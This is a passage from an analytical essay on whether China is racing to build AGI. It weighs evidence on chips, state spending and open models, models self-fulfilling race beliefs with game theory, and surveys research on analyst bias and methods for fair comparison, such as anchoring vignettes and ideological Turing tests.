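Once a judge has settled what the words mean, she can check some of the claim today, including what Beijing pays for, which companies get chips and how long regulators make them wait. These are present facts, even if some of the records are secret. Other parts are forecasts, and nobody can yet check whether these projects will produce AGI, whether the first country to have it will gain a lasting advantage, or whether Beijing would speed up if Washington slowed down. Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of an accident is worth accepting to avoid a Chinese lead. The word "racing" also carries a slight value judgment, since it suggests recklessness and "catching up" does not.

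The facts do not settle the policy, though people often argue about them because they care about the policy. Chan denies that Chinese policymakers are pursuing AGI, yet he told the committee that export controls are "a critical policy tool" and that the United States must keep an edge. Someone else who is convinced that Beijing is racing could want a treaty for that reason. An analyst who notices this has less to gain from exaggerating or denying the race.

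### What would tell the two accounts apart

An observation helps decide between two accounts only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose a judge starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing is racing to AGI. She then learns that hospitals in ten cities have installed AI. If that had a 90 percent chance of happening whether or not Beijing was racing, her estimate should stay at 50 percent. But suppose she learns that Beijing has ordered half a million chips moved to one laboratory. If she would have given that a 40 percent chance in a race and a 4 percent chance otherwise, she should now put the odds of a race at ten to one. These percentages are invented, but the hospital example shows why long lists of Chinese AI projects have persuaded so few people.

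State spending is one source of evidence. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The money was for chips, data, robots, drones, new materials and more, which fits the application account. A $138 billion national venture capital fund also fits that account, because robots and other physical AI are a key target. A single program of that size to train ever more capable models would be strong evidence of a race.

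Private spending also differs greatly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year. But Chinese companies have less capital and cannot buy the best chips, so the gap reflects these limits more than their goals.

Chip purchases are more informative because companies have some choice in them. The best American chip that China can buy legally is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders had been few because China was trying to build its own supply. A government determined to reach AGI as soon as possible would presumably let its companies buy every H200 they could get. One that cared more about not depending on the United States ten years from now would accept the delay. The evidence is stronger because it comes from Bessent, who believes in the race. But legal orders do not measure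 everything that Chinese companies use. In the leaked minutes, Liang said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and other companies rent such chips abroad.

A judge should also look at who gets the chips. Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest AI chips, fewer than it sold to the large internet companies. If anyone in Beijing were directing chips toward AGI, the laboratory most openly devoted to it should have received more. The new Five-Year Plan gives central planners more control over where data centers go. This resembles the centralization that ChinaTalk's writer said to watch for, but DigiChina's *Forum* explains it as an attempt to stop local officials from wasting money on centers that nobody needs. It cites a cloud utilization rate of about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. Figures for total capacity are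 less helpful. CSET's study gives a projected 30 exaflops for Wuhan in 2025, or 30 billion billion calculations per second, but that does not show whether one laboratory was using the capacity to train a model or thousands of firms were sharing it.

Beijing's attitude to open models may become the best test. If the application account is right, China has a reason to let anyone download its models, since its success depends on people using them. A government that expected the next model to bring a decisive advantage would be foolish to give it away. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi again praised open models and described AI as a public good. Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models. Such limits would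 support the race account, unless Beijing imposed them only in response to American restrictions.

Censorship of forecasts about AGI is harder to interpret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. If Chinese laboratories suddenly stopped publishing research on self-improving AI, a judge should take it seriously. But a government might also suppress predictions of AGI because they made people fear for their jobs. There is little sign of either so far. The Western forecasts that Duff studied are freely available in China, and the cuts he found mostly concerned geopolitics rather than AGI. Qiushi has since discussed the danger of AI with goals of its own, and Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could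 direct its own improvement.

All these tests depend on what outsiders can see. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that the two governments and the companies have little incentive to disclose progress or difficulties, and that the truth often stays hidden until a release like DeepSeek's R1 reveals it. A cluster of half a million chips is hard to hide because satellites can photograph its power lines and buildings. It is easier to hide a change in an existing laboratory's goal, which an official could make in one conversation. The lack of a visible giant program is therefore good evidence that China doesn't have one, but weaker evidence that nobody in Beijing has decided to start one.

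On the evidence available in December 2026, several leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the state supports some of the research. The central government has probably not made reaching AGI first its overriding goal. People in Washington and Beijing could accept all of this and still disagree about what AGI is for.

### When belief in a race starts one

The verdict might not stay true for long, perhaps partly because of how people react to it. As Paraná warned, if each government expects the other to race, both may speed up and make their expectations true.

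With the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave for the prisoner's dilemma, beliefs about the rival make no difference, because racing gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does. Those beliefs do matter if both countries would most like to hold back together. Suppose that outcome is worth 4 points to each, and racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because a country that rushes may lose control of its own AI. As before, each gets 2 if both race, and a country that holds back alone gets 0.

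Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's estimate, that Beijing will race. On average, holding back yields 4(1 − *p*) points and racing yields 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is below one third. At 30 percent, Washington expects 2.8 points from holding back and 2.7 from racing. At 40 percent, it expects 2.4 and 2.6. A leaked transcript that raised the estimate from 30 to 40 percent could be enough to make Washington race. If Beijing reasons the same way, it will start racing too, and the analysts who read the transcript as a sign of a Chinese race will appear to have been right.

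Chips offer the best evidence that fear of a race can help speed up a real one. China had been trying to build a chip industry since the 1990s and set ambitious targets in 2014, so American controls did not start the effort. But Chan says that two waves of controls, under Trump's first administration and then under Biden's, pushed it "into high gear". Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up 41 percent of it. This is a race to make chips, however, and China might use them for factories rather than for AGI.

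A verdict about present facts can be neutral even if it changes what it describes, though a skeptic about neutral judges could deny this. A doctor who tells a patient that his blood pressure is high may raise it further by worrying him, but the reading was still correct when she took it. Likewise, if there was no central Chinese program in December 2026, that will remain true of December 2026 even if there is one by the following March. The judge has to date her verdict and be ready to issue another. The articles by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke and by ChinaTalk's anonymous writer should therefore be read as findings about 2025.

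Forecasts are a more serious problem. With the payoffs above, either forecast, "both countries will race" or "neither will race", comes true if both governments believe it. A judge whom both governments trust could publish either one and turn out to be right, so she cannot use accuracy to choose between them. Few analysts have that much influence, but someone who chairs a commission that advises Congress, as Schmidt once did, cannot ignore the problem.

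She can avoid some of this by making her forecasts conditional. "If Washington stops Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, Beijing will probably put more money into its own chips" is a forecast both sides can check later, and it doesn't imply that a race is inevitable. If they insist on knowing whether there will be a race, she has to decide which answer she is willing to help make true, which she can't do from the facts alone.

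## Whether analysts can correct for their own assumptions

Few of the analysts who argued about whether China was racing to AGI changed sides when new evidence arrived. They may have weighed it fairly and found it weak. But they had also decided beforehand which facts to collect and what a Chinese official probably meant, and people often make such decisions without noticing. Psychologists and intelligence officers have studied how this happens, and some have tested ways to prevent it.

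### Filling in a silence

Between 1978 and 1986, the CIA officer Richards Heuer wrote a series of articles on errors of judgment for the agency's analysts. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects them for the public. One of these errors is mirror imaging, in which an analyst who doesn't know what others will do assumes they will do what she would do in their place. American intelligence failed to predict India's nuclear tests of May 1998, although the party that had just won India's election had openly said it wanted nuclear weapons. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

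Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, written by a participant in many meetings between Chinese, American and European experts, explains that Chinese officials say little about AGI in public, while Americans debate it almost daily. Americans fill the gap with their own assumptions, and some wonder whether China is hiding a "Manhattan Project–style" program. The original Manhattan Project was American, and in 2024 a US commission recommended a new one for AGI. Someone who expects AGI to decide everything would probably build it in secret, and may conclude that a quiet government is doing so. But that conclusion assumes that China's leaders share this expectation, which is the point in dispute.

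Silence can be good evidence if it is sudden, like the silence Flyorov noticed about nuclear fission. But Chinese officials never talked about AGI as Americans do, so there was no sudden silence. Chinese scientists and company founders do talk about it, though Geopolitechs adds that they often mean different things by it, even within one company.

Chinese analysts can make the same mistake. Some commentators in Global Times read the American quarrel over a slowdown as a single policy of containment. Large companies in China rarely oppose the government in public, so these commentators may expect to find coordination behind an American disagreement. The two American camps may share an aim, but showing that they do requires evidence from the United States.

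An analyst who has been warned about mirror imaging can also overcorrect and decide that foreigners are nothing like her. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, retells the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where two owners would bet equal sums at even odds although one bird was visibly weaker. The owner of the weaker bird was showing loyalty to his allies and saving face, though an outsider who imagined making that bet would take him for a fool. Yet he presumably also knew what the money was worth. Likewise, China's leaders may care more than Americans do about factories and self-reliance and still fear falling behind.

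### Why people rarely catch themselves

An analyst who looks for her own bias will probably find too little, as three studies reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) by the psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross suggest. The psychologists first asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Students at a selective university might have had some reason to think so, but another 30 students also rated themselves as less biased than their own classmates, at 5.05 against 5.85. The difference probably isn't just vanity, because they did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates or to be less afraid of public speaking, which are weaknesses people notice in themselves.

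In the second study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. Pronin and colleagues then told them that 70 to 80 percent of people overrate themselves this way and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said it would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Some of the others were presumably right, since about half of any group is better than average. But if these 91 were typical of Stanford students, at least 33 of the 79 were wrong to place themselves in the better half, which is more than the 19 who admitted exaggerating.

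In the third study, people judged themselves and someone else at the same time. Pairs of strangers took a test of "social intelligence", and the experimenter randomly gave one person in each pair a high score and the other a low score. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. People in these pairs were asked how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. They rated the influence at 4.30 out of 7 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. When the question mentioned a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

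Pronin (2007) gives two main explanations besides the wish to think well of oneself. People judge their own bias by looking inward, although bias mostly works outside awareness. They also believe they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. Heuer had earlier drawn on cognitive psychology to make the first point in *Thinking About Thinking*, the opening chapter of his book, writing that people have no conscious experience of most of what happens in their minds.

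Zhu Songchun may have shown the second tendency in the interview that Geopolitechs published. He said that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money and attract attention. He could be right, but he applied this suspicion only to companies. He heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which also needs money and attention, and in the same interview he called his virtual child, Tongtong, "really the first AGI agent".

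### One question and 73 teams

Even analysts with no stake in the answer can reach different conclusions from the same facts. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of social scientists the same survey data from 31 countries and asked each team to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Everyone who finished would be a coauthor whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

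The teams ran 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the results showed no clear effect, a quarter linked immigration to less support, and 17 percent linked it to more. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two ways of measuring immigration. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that these data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues then recorded 107 of the teams' choices, such as which countries to include, and measured the teams' expertise and prior beliefs. Together, these explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the numerical results.

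The finding is less alarming than it sounds. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the teams used two measures of immigration and six social policies, so they were testing several hypotheses and their results should be expected to differ. Much of the variation was between models run by the same team, and most estimates were close to zero. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al*, conceded to other critics that they should have paid more attention to how consistently small the effects were. The teams agreed much more on the size of the effect than on whether it existed.

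The immigration question may also have been unusually open to interpretation. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took 100 published studies from many fields and had at least five people reanalyze the data from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 percent led to the original conclusion, 24 percent to no effect or an unclear result, and 2 percent to the opposite conclusion. Agreement might be lower for research in general, because they left out studies whose results they could not first reproduce by following the published steps. Nearly half of the experimental claims held up in every reanalysis, compared with fewer than a third of the observational ones.

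No experiment can test whether China is racing to AGI. Analysts also choose their own data and definition of AGI, which gives them far more freedom than the 73 teams had. Two honest analysts could easily disagree because one counted chips and the other read speeches, so disagreement alone is poor evidence that either is biased.

### Whether results follow researchers' politics

George Borjas, an economist known for his work on the costs of immigration, and Breznau reanalyzed the same experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026). Before seeing the data, the participating researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 of the 71 teams with numerical results as favorable to immigration and 9 as opposed. The favorable teams tended to report that immigration raised support for social policies,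 and the opposed teams that it lowered support. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience, Borjas and Breznau found a difference between the two groups as large as the gap between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.

The original analysis had found no such pattern. Borjas and Breznau argue that it looked for the influence of researchers' politics while holding their choices of method constant, even though politics would influence the results through those choices. Five choices, including which countries and survey years to use, accounted for about two thirds of the gap. Researchers who reviewed the methods without knowing the results or the teams' identities gave the highest marks to teams with moderate views. But those teams may simply have used more conventional methods, which are not always better.

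*Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) objects that the way the disciplines were coded effectively removed four teams whose results contradicted the pattern. With these teams put back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's finding that the effect was not significant in 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis they tried. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and found the effect in 88 percent of them. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Breznau and Borjas replied that nothing needed correcting, and in another version of the reply they called the charge of a coding error "simply false".

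They added that their critics had checked more than ten studies and found fault with all of them, which they said suggested bias. The pattern could also arise because people tend to check studies they already suspect, and either way it doesn't show whether the four teams belonged in the analysis. The dispute is about whether researchers' choices produce the results they want, and settling it now depends on judging which of two pairs of researchers made better choices.

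The evidence that politics shaped the results is weak, because it rests partly on nine teams and the three groups' average estimates were close together before the adjustments. The evidence that methods matter is much stronger. A judge who learns that an analyst wants tighter chip controls therefore has a reason to examine the analyst's methods, but she should not assume in advance what is wrong with them.

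### What analysts risk by speaking

Outside an experiment, analysts also have to think about access and their careers. In 2018 Greitens and Truex surveyed more than 500 social scientists who study China for *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*. About 9 percent said that in the past ten years the authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for an interview about their work. Of those who used archives, 26 percent had been denied access. Five percent of researchers reported some difficulty getting a visa.

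Many more had changed their research or how they described it. According to Inside Higher Ed, 48.9 percent had described a project differently while in China, 23.7 percent had moved its focus away from the most sensitive parts, and 15.5 percent had abandoned a project. Describing a project tactfully need not change its findings, but abandoning it keeps any findings from reaching readers. The survey did not concern AI in particular, and Truex stresses in *Researching China in Hard Times* that "rare but real" described the situation at the time. It also doesn't follow that every published finding is too kind to Beijing. Scholars who can no longer visit China have less to lose by criticizing the government, but they have to guess more often at what people there think.

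Scholars inside China risk more, and *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they censor themselves because of Party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from their peers. An adviser in Beijing who thought the leadership was badly underestimating AGI might say so in a private memo but leave it out of a published article. An American who read only the article would overestimate how far Chinese experts agree with their government.

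In Washington the pressure comes more from money. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War." Transformer reports that Scale had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

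Anthropic supports chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both arguments assume a contest with China, and each company favors the position that suits its business.

The pressures in the two countries are not equivalent. An American who criticizes the account of AGI as a race may lose a grant or an invitation, but can still publish the criticism and often finds a sponsor. A Chinese scholar who publicly contradicts the Party risks punishment by the state.

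### Why an interest does not refute a claim

Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker article that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

If someone seeking money would claim that a Chinese AGI program exists whether or not it does, the claim shouldn't change a judge's estimate of how likely the program is. Lowering the estimate would be a mistake, because the speaker's need for money doesn't make the program less likely. If the speaker provides a satellite photograph, the judge can have it examined whatever the speaker's motives.

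Judging claims by who funds them also leads to odd results. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has funded CSET, where Hannas and Chang argue that China is pursuing AGI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which published an article arguing that the race is overstated and disclosing the funding. Someone who rejected everything the foundation funded would have to reject both arguments.

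Interests do more harm when they determine what people investigate. If companies pay ten people to look for Chinese progress and nobody to look for Chinese failures, all ten reports may be accurate and still leave the reader with the wrong impression. Discounting each report a little wouldn't fix that, because the reader would still lack a report on Chinese failures.

### Which remedies work

Telling people to be fair seems to do little. In 1984 psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting it deters murder and one suggesting it doesn't. Students tend to find the study they agree with more convincing and to come away more certain. Asking them to be as objective as possible did not prevent this. They did better when asked to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same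 way if the same methods had produced the opposite result.

An analyst can test for bias by imagining that the evidence pointed the other way. In leaked minutes, Liang called AGI DeepSeek's "main quest". The analyst can ask whether she would have mentioned that Bloomberg had not verified the minutes if Liang had instead told investors that AGI was a distraction. If she raises that doubt about only one of the two versions, she has found a bias that introspection might have missed. But the exercise only reverses the answer, so an analyst who asks "What if China isn't racing?" is still thinking about races and may never wonder whether that is a useful way to describe what Beijing does.

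Heuer's remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks where the two conflict, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. She is supposed to focus on refuting explanations, including her favorite. Intelligence agencies taught the method for years before anyone tested it properly.

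Two experiments published in 2019 had disappointing results for analysis of competing hypotheses, a method meant to reduce analysts' bias. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a known answer. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The experiment found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, and some sign that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith's experiment found that the method did not reduce confirmation bias or the tendency to give too much weight to evidence because of when it arrived.

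These were short exercises on invented problems, so the method might work better for a team that spends months on a question. The table may still be useful as a record, since a colleague can see which explanation the analyst left out. But an analyst of China who has filled one in has no good reason to think she is now free of bias.

Training has done somewhat better. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested computer games and videos that taught people about biases important in intelligence work. One was social projection, the assumption that other people are like oneself, which is close to mirror imaging. A single session with a game reduced the biases by at least 31 percent immediately and at least 23 percent two months later. However, the tests resembled the training, and nobody has shown that players judge foreign governments better afterward.

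The largest improvement came from combining people's answers. In 2018 Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami compared probability estimates from analysts who had used Heuer's method and analysts who had not. Those who had not were slightly more accurate. The researchers then corrected estimates that did not total 100 percent. For example, if an analyst gave a 60 percent chance that Beijing is racing and a 60 percent chance that it isn't, both numbers would have to come down. Correcting the estimates and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61 percent.

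Averaging analysts' estimates reduces their individual errors, which partly cancel out, but not the error they share. Suppose each estimate is off by a shared error *b* plus an individual error that is typically of size *s* and equally likely to go either way. If the individual errors are independent, the average of *n* estimates has an expected squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*n*. If *b* is 10 percentage points and *s* is 20, one analyst is typically off by about 22 points, the average of 16 analysts by about 11, and the average of 1,000 by about 10.

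Averaging would therefore reduce the kind of scatter that Breznau and colleagues found, but would help much less with mirror imaging. If everyone in a group of American analysts assumes that a serious government would want AGI first, their average will contain that assumption too. Adding analysts from Beijing would help if they made different errors, but less so if they censored themselves or had learned what AGI is from the same American essays.

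### Declaring a position

Some researchers tell readers where they stand instead of trying to appear neutral. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak did this when the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, launched a series of essays on stories about Chinese technology. They wrote that in the institute's own work "we take clear positions on regulation or outright bans of certain technologies". They objected to people using the supposed arms race with China to argue against restraining American companies, and wanted both Chinese and American actors held accountable for violating rights.

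The declaration is useful to readers. AI Now wants regulation, and the race account is one of the main arguments against it, so AI Now has a reason to find that account weak. A reader who knows this can check whether the essays leave out evidence of Chinese ambition. But the declaration does not show what they left out, and it is hardly a complete list of the writers' assumptions, because people can declare only the positions they know they have.

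It is doubtful that declaring a position makes a writer less biased. The closest evidence comes from a 2005 experiment on financial conflicts of interest by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. People estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, and those who also had to disclose this incentive suggested about $24. The people they advised allowed for some of the exaggeration, but not enough. Advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or may have expected listeners to discount what they said.

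Holding a political conviction is different from being paid a bonus for high guesses, and a researcher with a reputation to protect may become more careful after declaring a conviction. Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on a conflict of interest in the first place. The immigration experiment can't show what effect disclosure had, because all the researchers stated their views beforehand, leaving no comparison group that hadn't. They also disclosed their views only to the organizers, not publicly.

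On present evidence, a declared position mainly helps readers decide what to check. Harding's strong objectivity requires more than a declaration. AI Now could come closer to it by asking someone who accepts the race account to review its essays before publication, and by printing the objections it could not answer.

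## How to compare the two accounts on equal terms

An analyst who cannot see her own bias can still reduce its effect on a comparison by deciding in advance whom to compare and what to ask about each side, and by letting the people she describes correct her. Researchers have developed several ways of doing this, mostly for problems unrelated to AGI.

### Matching the speakers

A fair comparison of the two accounts uses speakers with similar jobs and audiences. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, says in a clip on a Brookings podcast that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, calls AI a technology for the well-being of all humanity. Comparing these statements can make it seem that Americans want to win and the Chinese want to share, partly because Guo's job is to present China to foreigners, and foreign ministries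 try to sound generous. Guo would be better compared with a US State Department spokesperson, and Burgum with a Chinese minister addressing a Chinese audience.

To match speakers, the analyst first lists the kinds of people whose views matter to her question, such as ministers, company founders and engineers. For each kind, she finds Chinese and American speakers with similar jobs who address similar audiences at about the same time. She should choose them before she reads what they said, or she will be tempted to pick the ones who say what she expects. In his search for a middle way, Krikke went wrong in matching speakers, because he compared the views of people who sign open letters with government policy.

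People with the same job may not have the same influence. Segal, the head of digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that private American laboratories increasingly rival states in power. Amodei could publish a plan that his own president rejected. A Chinese laboratory's founder, who has the same job, could hardly do that.

Matching speakers also does not make any one of them typical of their peers. Segal wants policymakers to maintain the American lead. Mike Froman, the president of the same Council, has asked whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line", according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. An analyst who needed one American think-tank expert could find either emphasis at the Council. She would do better to take ten experts from each country, or to draw names at random from a list.

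### Explaining both sides in the same way

People tend to explain beliefs they share by the evidence for them, and beliefs they reject by something about the people who hold them. David Bloor, a sociologist of science, proposed a rule against this habit, called symmetry, in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). It says that the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs.

The quarrel over Jupiter's moons shows how to apply the rule. A symmetrical history describes what Galileo and Horky each saw and stood to gain, rather than saying that Galileo believed in the moons because he saw them and Horky denied them because he was stubborn. Horky had looked through Galileo's telescope too, and complained that it showed some single stars as double. Galileo had something to gain, since he named the moons after the Medici family, who then gave him a post at their court. A history that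 includes these facts can still conclude that Galileo was right.

Writers on AGI often break the rule without meaning to. Brookings attributes China's interest in efficient models and robots partly to its lack of chips and money, but describes the United States as simply "obsessed" with the race to AGI. Qian argued that resources could explain both countries' views.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin takes the opposite view from most of Washington, but his account has a similar problem. He argues that a decisive lead in AGI may be a mirage, and that the loudest believers in one are AI laboratories and investors who want light regulation and public money. He presents his own view as the product of 35 years spent helping American companies build technology businesses in China. That career taught him things few people in Washington know, but it may also have inclined him to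 favor open trade. A reader who holds both sides to the same standard would mention both effects.

The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that only research could show whether well-reasoned beliefs and prejudices form by the same process, and that Bloor had assumed the answer. The objection matters for AGI because the causes of scholars' positions may differ between the two countries. A scholar in Beijing may keep quiet for fear of punishment, and one in Washington for fear of losing a grant. The rule is safest if it requires the analyst to ask the same questions about both countries without assuming that the answers will match. She asks what each scholar risked by disagreeing and reports any difference she finds.

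### Letting each side correct its summary

In 2011 the American economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological Turing test. Alan Turing had suggested testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. In Caplan's version, people try to pass for their opponents. Suppose ten strategists who hold the race account answer a set of questions as if they held the application account, and ten planners who do hold it answer the same questions. Other holders of the application account then read the unsigned answers and guess which ones the planners wrote. If they are right only about half the time, the strategists can state the view as well as its supporters.

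In a simpler version, analysts can send each side a summary of its view and revise it until that side accepts it. For example, Anthropic objects to the word "race", so it would presumably ask for changes to a summary that said it wanted to win the race to AGI.

A strategist could pass Caplan's test by learning the right phrases. "Win-win cooperation" would sound authentic to many Chinese readers whether or not she understood why anyone believed in it. Follow-up questions about cases that the official texts do not cover would make it harder to pass this way. The simpler version has the opposite weakness, because it gives each side a veto, and a government may reject an accurate summary because it is embarrassing. The analyst can limit the veto by asking each side to approve only the description of its arguments, and by putting her own findings about its motives and conduct in a separate part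 that needs no approval.

Commitment to one view makes the task harder, even for people who mean well. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as earlier technologies had. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warn that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. They later wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three of the people behind "AI 2027", who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Both camps signed the essay, so both accepted its description of their views.

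### Measuring with fictional people

Survey answers are also hard to compare, because a person in Ohio and a person in Shenzhen may both say they are "very worried" about AI and mean different amounts of worry. Such answers can mislead badly. In Sen's figures on illness in Kerala, healthier people reported more sickness. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) starts from the same figures and offers a correction.

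Researchers asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a scale from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"). They then had each person rate five fictional people, who all lacked clean drinking water, on the same scale. Alison and her neighbors support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and seems likely to win. Moses cannot vote, thinks that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. These short descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. Moses has the same amount of say whoever reads about him, so if two readers rate him differently, they are using the scale differently.

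The correction replaces each person's own answer with its position among that person's ratings of the fictional people. With only Moses and Alison there are five positions: below Moses (1), level with him (2), between the two (3), level with Alison (4) and above her (5). In general, *n* vignettes give 2*n* + 1 positions. Suppose Li in Chengdu and Rosa in Puebla give these answers:

| | Own say | Moses | Alison | Corrected position |
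|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Rosa | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Li claims more say than Rosa does. But Li thinks even Moses, who cannot vote, has a lot of say, and he ranks himself below Moses. Rosa ranks herself above Moses, so after correcting for how each of them rates Moses, she has more say than Li.

If the steps on the scale were equal in size, the analyst could also measure distances. The corrected score is (*y* − *m*)/(*a* − *m*), where *y* is a person's own answer, *m* is their rating for Moses and *a* is their rating for Alison. This puts Moses at 0 and Alison at 1 for everybody. Li scores (3 − 4)/(5 − 4) = −1, and Rosa scores (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

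Something similar happened in the real survey, which covered 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002. The Chinese respondents reported more political influence than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their long-ruling party in a free election. But 40 percent of the Chinese respondents had placed themselves below Moses. In a statistical model that also allowed for age, sex and education, the correction turned a Chinese lead of 0.67 standard deviations into a Mexican lead of 0.36.

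King and colleagues counted this reversal as a success because it matched what they knew about the two political systems. That is a weak test, since they might have looked harder for errors if the correction had gone the other way. Their test for eyesight was much better. In surveys in China and Slovakia, respondents rated how well they could see, and half of them also read an eye chart. The uncorrected ratings showed almost no difference between the countries. On the chart, the average Chinese respondent saw at 6 meters what a person with normal vision sees at 10.8 meters, compared with 8.0 meters for the average Slovak respondent. The corrected ratings, like the chart, showed that the Chinese respondents had worse vision.

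The method needs two assumptions. Response consistency means that people judge themselves by the same standard they use for the fictional people. It fails if Li requires more influence to rate himself as having "a lot of say" than to rate Moses that way. Vignette equivalence means that everybody understands each description in the same way, apart from random errors. It failed when King and colleagues, testing health questions in sub-Saharan Africa, described somebody who could run 20 kilometers. Some people found the idea of running such a distance so odd that they doubted the runner's sanity, and so rated him as less healthy than somebody who could run only five.

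A survey of fears about AI could correct for differences in how people use the rating scale by describing three bookkeepers to respondents. The first has heard that AI may replace bookkeepers but seldom thinks about it. The second has started evening classes in another trade. The third lies awake most nights and has put off having a child. Respondents would rate how worried each bookkeeper is about losing work to AI, then rate their own worry. If a woman in Shenzhen calls herself "moderately worried" but more worried than the second bookkeeper, and a man in Ohio calls himself "very worried" but less worried than that bookkeeper, she is more worried than he is. Brauner and colleagues found more optimism among Chinese respondents than among Germans, and that difference might shrink or grow after this correction.

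The bookkeepers could mislead in the same way as the runner. Where most office workers take evening classes anyway, taking them would not be a sign of worry. People who think that fear of AI is unpatriotic might rate a fictional bookkeeper's fear accurately but understate their own. Each set of vignettes can measure only one thing, so fear of losing a job, fear of AI escaping human control, and hopes would all need separate sets. The correction works for questions of degree, but it cannot help with the question of what AI ought to be for, because the answers do not lie on a single scale.

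### Making opponents design the test

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on what evidence would settle their dispute, then collect it and publish the result together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped popularize the practice, preferred it to the usual exchange of critical articles. The method reduces the harm from bias because each side can refuse a test that favors the other.

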